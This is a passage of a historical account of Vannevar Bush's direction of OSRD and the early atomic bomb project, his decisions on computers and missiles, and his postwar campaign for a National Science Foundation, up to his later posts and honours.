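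In December 1941 Bush moved all uranium research from NDRC to his own supervision. He wanted a quick decision on production plants, according to the Department of Energy's history *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. He created a planning board to prepare the engineering and appointed Urey and the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother, to direct the research. By January 19, 1942, Roosevelt had approved the move from research to development. Roosevelt returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe.

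### Five routes to bomb material

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so separating it means exploiting a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium is made from uranium in a nuclear reactor, then called a pile. The pile needs a material to slow down the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Nobody knew which method would work on a large scale, and OSRD paid for research on five, which Conant called "horses" in a race.

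| Route | How it works | Program chief |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply | Lawrence |
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter molecules pass through a porous barrier slightly faster | Urey |
| Centrifuge | Spinning pushes heavier molecules outward | Urey |
| Graphite pile | Graphite slows the neutrons | Compton |
| Heavy-water pile | Water containing a heavy form of hydrogen slows the neutrons | Compton, with Urey studying heavy water |

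By early February 1942, OSRD had signed ten contracts with twelve institutions, worth just over $1 million. On February 20 Conant recommended pursuing all five routes until July 1, by which time he hoped one would pull ahead. He thought the research would cost no more than $17 million even if all five continued at full speed until the end of the year.

Bush would have been guessing if he had chosen a single method of producing material for the bomb at the start of 1942. No method proved clearly best, and the project dropped only the centrifuge, in late 1942. Electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion both helped enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and graphite piles produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

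### Handing the project to the Army

In March 1942 Bush sent Roosevelt an estimate by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that 2.5 to 5 kilograms of uranium-235 could explode with the force of about 2,000 tons of TNT. Bush had asked the chemist George Kistiakowsky to check the calculations. On June 17 Bush requested $85 million for four pilot plants, and Roosevelt replied only, "Do you have the money?"

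OSRD did not have the means to build the plants. On Bush's advice, Roosevelt gave the project to the Army, although the Navy had shown far more interest and was already studying atomic power for ships. Bush believed the Navy would not listen to him and could not manage such large construction projects. His long dispute with Admiral Bowen had probably influenced that opinion, but the Army did build the plants in time.

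The new arrangement began badly. The Army took over large-scale work in June 1942, while OSRD kept the research. But the Army was slow to choose sites, and the project's low priority for scarce supplies would have delayed the pilot plants by three months. Bush complained to senior War Department officials. In September the Army put Brigadier General Leslie Groves in charge, and within days he approved a site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and obtained the highest priority for supplies.

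On September 23 Bush proposed a small committee to steer the project, and Stimson, Marshall and the others at the meeting agreed. Bush chaired this Military Policy Committee, with Conant as his alternate and one member each from the Army and Navy. The Department of Energy compares the committee to a company's board of directors, with Groves as the vice president in charge of operations. The Army then took over OSRD's research contracts, and by May 1, 1943, OSRD's role was practically over. Bush no longer ran the research but still helped set policy.

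The Department of Energy counts $0.5 million in appropriations for the project under NDRC alone, $14.6 million under OSRD and $2.2 billion under the Army. These are sums the government set aside for the bomb, which may differ from the value of the contracts or what contractors had spent by a given date. The civilian agencies received less than 1 percent of this total, but they paid for the research that allowed Bush to recommend spending the rest.

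### Britain and the use of the bomb

Bush favored atomic cooperation with Britain in October 1941, but a year later he and Conant thought a joint project would pose security risks and be harder to manage. The Military Policy Committee recommended giving the British only information about technologies they were working on, and Roosevelt agreed.

In July 1943 Bush was in London to learn about British antisubmarine research. He and Stimson met Prime Minister Winston Churchill, who pressed them hard to resume the exchange. Bush defended American policy, but when he returned to Washington he learned that Roosevelt had sided with the British. The Quebec Agreement then merged the two countries' projects, and Bush joined the committee that oversaw the arrangement.

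In October 1944, Allied investigators of German atomic research assured Bush that Germany's project posed no danger, but the American project continued. In May 1945 Bush joined the Interim Committee, which advised the new president, Harry Truman, on atomic weapons. The committee recommended using the bomb against an industrial target in Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Bush shared responsibility for this advice, but Truman made the decision. Bush and Conant had begun looking for ways to avoid a nuclear arms race after the war. On July 16 Bush watched the first atomic explosion, in New Mexico, and afterwards took off his hat to Oppenheimer.

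### The computer Bush would not fund

In September 1940 Norbert Wiener asked Bush for NDRC money to build a digital computer. Bush refused because he did not think anyone could finish it before the war ended. Supporters of digital computers blamed the refusal on his preference for analog machines. The Science History Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Vannevar Bush* similarly criticizes him as "an analog man to the end".

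ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, seems at first to support Bush's forecast. The Army provided the money in June 1943, but J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who built it at the University of Pennsylvania, did not finish it until December 1945. The Army Research Laboratory puts the final cost at $486,804.22.

But ENIAC was late partly because its funding was late. It took about two and a half years to build, so a machine started in September 1940 and built at the same pace would have been ready in early 1943. The comparison is rough, because Wiener had proposed a different machine and electronics improved quickly during the war. Colossus, a British electronic codebreaking machine, is stronger evidence against Bush's decision. It was first running in 1943, and ten improved models were in use by the end of the war. It was built for one kind of task, but it shows that a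 large electronic digital machine could be useful before the war ended.

Bush supported some work on digital computing. Randell (1982), a historian of computing, reports that NDRC helped pay for Bush's own digital project, the Rapid Arithmetical Machine. Tommy Flowers, the chief designer of Colossus, later reviewed reports on the project and had "hardly any doubt" that it would have led to something like ENIAC if it had continued.

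In late 1942, after work on Bush's machine had stopped, the Navy took over a related electronics group at the National Cash Register Company for codebreaking. The Army had been counting on the group for a calculator and had to look elsewhere. *Military Roots*, a chapter in a history of the computer industry, suggests that the takeover may have led the Army to ENIAC.

NDRC's doubts about ENIAC continued after the Army had begun paying for it. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann was looking for machines to help with atomic bomb calculations. Warren Weaver, the head of NDRC's Applied Mathematics Panel, gave him several leads but left out ENIAC, according to *The Electronic Computers, Part 4* (2017). There is no evidence that Bush ordered the omission. Von Neumann heard about ENIAC by chance that June, from an Army mathematician he met at a railway station. By the spring of 1945, according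 to the website History of Information, NDRC had become very interested in electronic computers.

Analog machines were still useful during the war. Owens calls the Rockefeller Differential Analyzer the most important computer in the United States when the war ended, though he admits the digital pioneers would disagree. Two electromechanical digital machines, at Harvard and Bell Laboratories, were significantly slower at calculating the paths of shells. Bush therefore had good reasons to put other work first in 1940, but ENIAC's completion date does not prove he was right.

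### Rockets and missiles

Before the war, Bush had said he could not understand how a serious scientist or engineer could "play around with rockets". OSRD developed unguided rockets, but it had nothing comparable to the V-1, the V-2 ballistic missile or the guided glide bombs that German aircraft used against ships. Bush did not consult Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, whom many contemporaries regarded as a crank. In May 1944 Bush had to travel to London to warn General Dwight Eisenhower about the V-1 and V-2. The only countermeasure he could recommend was to bomb the launch sites, which the Allies did.

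Gross and Sampat explain that OSRD put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because its leaders regarded the rockets as weapons for a future war. This followed Bush's rule of asking whether a project would help win the current war. The United States also needed missiles less because it had bombers that could reach distant targets. But neglecting missiles left Bush poorly prepared to advise on defending against German ones.

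His later skepticism is harder to defend, because by 1949 he no longer had a wartime deadline that justified putting missiles aside. In his book *Modern Arms and Free Men*, published that year, he wrote that intercontinental missiles would not be technically feasible "for a long time to come", if ever. The Soviet Union successfully tested one in 1957.

### OSRD's effect on later invention

In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat studied what happened to American invention in the decades after OSRD's research. They collected records of 2,254 contracts and identified 3,137 patented inventions that OSRD had funded, including some from the atomic bomb project. They compared these with other American patents in clusters, their term for one area of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard.

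Each cluster has an "OSRD rate", the share of its patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD funded. If inventors filed 200 patents and OSRD had funded 20 of them, for example, the rate would be 10 percent. The main calculation covers patents from 1930 to 1970 and has this form:

ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect accounts for lasting differences between clusters, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all of them. β, which can differ from year to year, measures how much more clusters with higher OSRD rates had grown since the start of the period. Before 1940, the difference in growth was not statistically significant.

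In the 2022 revision of the working paper, Gross and Sampat found that doubling the OSRD rate was associated with about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. The most heavily funded clusters produced 40 to 50 percent more patents a year by 1970 than clusters without OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell, but by 1965 were more than ten times their prewar level.

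Most of this growth did not come from OSRD's contractors or from patents that cited its inventions. The growth was also similar whether clusters had more or less government-funded invention after the war. Gross and Sampat think wartime research started a process in which skilled people and companies attracted others to the same places. They found more patents from new firms and from firms that moved into the clusters.

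OSRD did not distribute its contracts at random, so other differences between the clusters could explain part of the result, although their similar growth before the war makes this less likely. The effect appeared only in counties already in the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s and was strongest in electrical technology. Some of the gains may have come from losses in other places, since patenting declined in lightly funded clusters after the war. To look for a national effect, Gross and Sampat compared the United States with Britain and France. In the most heavily funded technologies, American patenting after the war was more than 40 percent higher, relative to the other two countries, than expected from earlier trends and other technologies.

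These results measure OSRD as a whole and cannot show how much Bush contributed as director, because nobody can observe what the agency would have done under someone else. The growth in Middlesex County has the clearest connection to one of his decisions, because he chose MIT for the radar laboratory, but it also depended on the laboratory's staff and on the companies that came later.

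## What did Bush argue for and do after the war, and how was he honored?

By late 1944 Bush was planning what should replace OSRD. On November 17 Roosevelt sent him a letter with four questions: how to release the results of wartime research, how to continue its medical work, how the government could aid research in peacetime, and how to find and train young scientists. In *The National Science Foundation*, the agency's own historian, Mazuzan, writes that Bush had maneuvered to get the request, partly to counter a plan already before Congress. Bush appointed a committee for each question. Roosevelt died in April 1945, so Bush submitted his report to Truman that July.

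### The argument of *Science, the Endless Frontier*

In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) began with the hope of full employment after the war. He argued that more jobs would require new products, which rest on new principles that come from basic research. Nobody can predict which study will lead to something useful, but Bush thought it statistically certain that some would. He called the knowledge gained from basic research "scientific capital".

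He then explained why the government should pay for basic research. It rarely earns money for the company that does it, so industry would neglect it. Universities did most of it, but their research spending had risen only from $20 million in 1930 to $31 million in 1940. Over the same decade, industry and government spending, almost all of it on applied research, rose from $140 million to $309 million. The United States had also relied on discoveries from Europe, which the war had devastated.

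Bush's own agency was an awkward example for this argument, because it had mostly applied existing knowledge. He admitted this, writing that the country had been "living on our fat" and needed to rebuild its stock of knowledge. That is a good reason for someone to do basic research, but it does not show how much of it each country must fund itself. Bush claimed that a nation dependent on others for basic knowledge would fall behind in industry and trade, but the main text of the report contains no measurements to support this.

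Writers still disagree about Bush's argument that curiosity-driven research produces technology. Daniel Sarewitz called it a "bald-faced but beautiful lie" in The New Atlantis. A later essay there defended Bush by tracing the unpredictable origins of Second World War technologies. Tufts Now (2025) credits the partnerships that followed the report with winning the Space Race and the Cold War, though nobody could prove so large a claim.

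### The agency Bush proposed

Bush wanted a single National Research Foundation to support medicine, the natural sciences, long-range military research, scholarships and scientific publishing. The president would choose about nine unpaid members from outside the government, and they would appoint the director. The foundation would have no laboratories of its own. It would commit money for five years or longer, and universities would control their own staff and methods.

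The war had interrupted the training of scientists, and Bush estimated the shortage at about 150,000 bachelor's degrees. One of his committees proposed 24,000 undergraduate scholarships and 900 graduate fellowships, costing about $30 million a year. The recipients would join a National Science Reserve, which the government could call on in wartime. According to Mazuzan, the proposed budget for the whole foundation was $33.5 million in the first year and $122.5 million by the fifth.

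### Senator Kilgore's rival plan

Harley Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat from West Virginia, had been introducing science bills since 1942. He freely admitted he knew nothing about science. The Wilson Quarterly describes his aim as planning federal research for social purposes, such as helping small businesses and controlling pollution.

Bush wrote a twelve-page letter objecting that Kilgore's 1943 bill put military preparedness ahead of understanding nature, according to *NSF and postwar US science* (Blevins, 2020). Although Bush headed a weapons agency, he did not think a wartime agency was a good model for peacetime science.

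On July 19, 1945, the day the White House released Bush's report, Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington introduced a bill based on it. OSRD staff had drafted the bill. Bush had not consulted Kilgore, who felt double-crossed and introduced a new bill the following Monday. The table compares the two plans with the law that Congress eventually passed.

| Issue | Bush | Kilgore | Law of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
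| Who appoints the director | The foundation's members | The president | The president |
| Type of research | Basic, plus long-range military work | Basic and applied | Basic |
| Patents on funded inventions | Researchers' institutions usually keep them; the government gets a free license | The government owns them | Vague wording |
| Social sciences | Left out | Included | Allowed under "other sciences", but not named |
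| Where the money goes | To the most promising research, with no regional formula | Shared among regions | No "undue concentration" |

Bush was more flexible on some of these points than the table suggests. He called the social sciences important but took Roosevelt's questions to be about the natural sciences. He also wanted to build up weaker medical schools, especially in regions without strong medical research, and to fund promising institutions as well as proven ones.

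Patents were as contentious as the other issues, according to *Whose Drugs Are These?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Bush thought companies needed the incentive of patents to invest in new technology, while Kilgore feared that letting contractors keep them would concentrate industry in fewer hands.

But Bush sometimes opposed contractors. Wiesner writes that, as OSRD's director, he opposed private profit from inventions the government had paid for. In the Raytheon dispute, he threatened to fight Marshall in court, but they agreed to let an impartial committee decide.

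### Truman's veto

In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan. It gave control of the foundation to 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year. They would elect an executive committee of nine, which would normally appoint the director.

Truman vetoed the bill on August 6. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), he supported federal funding of basic research but objected to handing public money and national policy to people who were essentially private citizens. Two layers of part-time boards would stand between the president and the director, so the president could not hold the director responsible. Truman also saw a conflict of interest, since most members would probably work for institutions that could apply for the foundation's grants.

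Bush feared that a director chosen by the president would bring politics into decisions about research. He did not think of his plan as undemocratic. JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* quotes his 1947 testimony to Congress that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people", by which he meant Congress. His model was again NACA, whose members were also unpaid. Unlike NACA, which had its own laboratories, the foundation would give all its research money to outside institutions.

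Truman's point about conflicts of interest was strong. Bush's 1945 plan barred members from taking pay from profit-making companies that the foundation funded, but had no such rule for universities. A university president could have helped govern an agency that paid for research at his own university, as Compton and Conant had done during the war. The wartime emergency made that arrangement easier to defend than it would have been in a permanent system.

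The veto should not have surprised Bush or Congress, because Truman's budget officials had already told congressional committees that the president wanted to appoint the director.

### The National Science Foundation

Truman signed the act creating the National Science Foundation (NSF) on May 10, 1950, aboard a train in Idaho. Bush later said he had persuaded Truman not to veto it by describing the board as a buffer against people seeking favors. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950), Truman said the new bill met his earlier objections. The president would now appoint the director, so Truman had a good reason to sign regardless of what Bush told him.

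Bush asked Truman to leave him off the board because he expected the other members to elect him chairman and thought scientists were tired of seeing him run everything. When Truman told him he had some of the instincts of a politician, Bush asked what the president thought he had been doing in Washington for the past five or six years.

NSF kept several of Bush's main terms. It paid for basic research at universities and other outside institutions, and awarded graduate fellowships. It also had a part-time board of 24 eminent people. Congress let this board exercise the foundation's authority except where the act said otherwise, although Blevins calls the board advisory. It had much of the power Bush had wanted for it, but it could not appoint the director.

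Bush did not get the single large agency he had proposed. The 1950 act that created the National Science Foundation (NSF) left out his military division. It required a medical division, but NSF's first director, Alan Waterman, never set one up because another agency already supported so much medical research. Waterman also resisted pressure from the Bureau of the Budget to evaluate other agencies' research, arguing that NSF lacked the authority, although the act gave it that job.

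NSF was also much smaller than Bush had planned. The act limited its annual budget to $15 million, a cap that Congress removed in 1953. In fiscal year 1952, its first full year of operation, it received $3.5 million, about a tenth of what Bush had proposed for the first year. Large increases came only after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. NSF's budget for fiscal year 1959 was about $133 million, nearly three times the previous year's.

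### Why Bush wanted OSRD to close

Bush had set up OSRD for an emergency and did not want it to become permanent. It had put scientists to work on narrow problems, limited what each group could learn about the others' work, and drawn people away from basic research. In his 1945 report, he called for lifting these controls and warned against using wartime methods in peacetime. OSRD's flexible contracts also depended on wartime legal powers.

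Bush distrusted large government agencies. In a 1947 letter to Frank Jewett, he complained of the New Deal urge for "a great bureaucratic organization controlling everything in sight".

Bush still wanted civilians to do long-range military research with money directly from Congress. The National Academy of Sciences created a Research Board for National Security as a temporary measure, and Bush expected his proposed foundation to take over the work. But the board lasted only until 1946, four years before the National Science Foundation existed.

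Meanwhile, OSRD was handing over its projects. By the beginning of 1946, about a quarter of the program it had at the end of the war had gone to the armed services, most of it to the Navy. The agency stayed open until December 31, 1947, mainly to settle patent matters on its last contracts. In November 1947 it had 14 employees and 260 contracts still to close.

Other agencies filled the gap. With Bush's help, the Navy established the Office of Naval Research in 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb project's facilities in January 1947 and began supporting university physics. The Public Health Service took on medical research through its National Institute of Health. By 1949–50, the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for 90 percent of the government's $1 billion research and development budget.

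Besides weapons, this money paid for basic research. The Office of Naval Research funded a lot of unclassified work that had little to do with the Navy. It let scientists publish their results and asked eminent scientists to evaluate its projects. Waterman had been its chief scientist, and NSF later adopted many of its methods. University scientists thus got much of the freedom Bush wanted for them, but often from a military sponsor.

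### Did Bush's own methods cause the problem?

In *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, Owens blames the postwar failure of civilian oversight on the uncontrolled spread of contracts, which Bush's own wartime system had started.

Good evidence supports this view. Any agency with money could use a research contract, so the services could continue work at the same laboratories after OSRD withdrew. The laboratories had reasons to accept. In June 1945 Lee DuBridge, the head of MIT's Radiation Laboratory, argued for extending its program. If the laboratory closed suddenly, about 500 men under thirty would lose their draft deferments and could end up in the Army.

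But contracts are only part of the explanation. The Public Health Service preferred grants, which give researchers more freedom, and its medical program grew outside the agency Bush had planned. During the war, OSRD had used contracts on a huge scale while keeping civilians in charge, because Bush had the president's support and a large budget.

After the war no civilian agency had both. The Cold War increased military budgets, and Congress and Truman took five years to agree on the National Science Foundation. Bush was partly responsible for that delay, since he wanted its board to appoint the director. Contracts made it easy for the military services to take over university research, but the services might have taken over less if a well-funded civilian foundation had existed in 1946.

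### The memex

In July 1945 Bush also published "As We May Think" in the *Atlantic Monthly*. The article addressed the same problem as his Rapid Selector, how to find information in a large collection. He described the memex, an imaginary desk that would store a person's books, letters and records on microfilm and display them on screens. The user could link related items into a trail and follow it again later. The idea influenced later designers of hypertext, the linked text used on the web. In the 1960s Bush wrote that digital computers, transistors and videotape had made such a machine more feasible, but that cost would delay it. He helped launch Project INTREX, an MIT program to develop similar technology for libraries. According to Wiesner, the project showed that engineers could solve the technical problems, but cost remained a barrier.

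### Atomic weapons

In September 1944 Bush and Conant warned Secretary of War Stimson that the United States could not keep its lead in atomic weapons for long. They thought another country with good technical resources could catch up in three or four years, and they proposed international exchange of scientific information, with inspections. In his 1945 report, Bush similarly argued that foreign scientists would in time rediscover whatever the United States kept secret. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, slightly later than Bush and Conant had forecast.

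In November 1945 Truman met the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, to discuss atomic energy. Bush took part and prepared the final draft of an agreement proposing that the United Nations control atomic energy. The United Nations set up a commission the next year, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan.

Bush did not oppose nuclear weapons as such. As a member of the Interim Committee, he had supported using the bomb against Japan, and in 1951 he gave a radio address for the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for stronger armed forces.

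In 1952 Bush served on a State Department panel on disarmament, led by Oppenheimer. He urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to postpone the first test of a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from nuclear fusion and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. Bush thought the Soviet Union might agree to ban such tests, but only if the United States had not already carried one out. A ban would not need inspectors on Soviet territory, because other countries could detect a large explosion from far away. He also thought the next president should make the decision. The United States tested the bomb on November 1, three days before the presidential election.

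Nobody can know whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a ban. Its scientists were already working on a thermonuclear weapon and tested one in August 1953. But if the United States had postponed its own test for a few months, it could have found out while giving up fairly little military advantage.

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. The charges included his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. Bush testified for him and objected to putting a man on trial for his opinions. When the commission ruled against him, Bush said he still had complete confidence in Oppenheimer's loyalty and added, "Our internal security system has run wild."

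### Later posts

| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| 1946–47 | Chairman of the Joint Research and Development Board of the War and Navy departments |
| 1947–48 | Chairman of its successor, the Research and Development Board |
| Until 1955 | President of the Carnegie Institution of Washington |
| 1957–59 | Chairman of the MIT Corporation, the university's governing body; honorary chairman until 1971 |
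| 1957–62 | Chairman of Merck, a drug company whose board he had joined in 1949 |

Bush tried to coordinate the armed services' research through the two military boards. In December 1945 he had warned that a scramble between the services over weapons research would be a "catastrophe". Owens lists the Research and Development Board among Bush's postwar frustrations, along with NSF and the Atomic Energy Commission, and notes that Bush gave a generally happier account in his 1970 memoirs. Karl Compton took over the board in October 1948.

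While at the Carnegie Institution, Bush arranged for it to run the Mount Wilson and Palomar observatories jointly with Caltech. He also continued to invent. He designed an automatic microtome, which cuts thin slices of tissue for study under a microscope, and valves for the heart and for treating hydrocephalus, a buildup of fluid in the brain. He spent years on free-piston engines and received three patents for them.

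### Honors

The American Institute of Electrical Engineers gave Bush its Edison Medal in 1943. Truman awarded him the Medal for Merit in 1948 for his war work, and Britain made him an honorary knight the same year. In early 1964 President Lyndon Johnson presented him with the 1963 National Medal of Science, although Bush preferred to call himself an engineer. In 1970 President Richard Nixon gave the Atomic Pioneer Award to Bush, Conant and Groves.

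MIT named its materials research building after Bush. He died in Belmont, Massachusetts, on June 28, 1974, at 84. In 1980 NSF's governing board created the Vannevar Bush Award for public service in science and technology.
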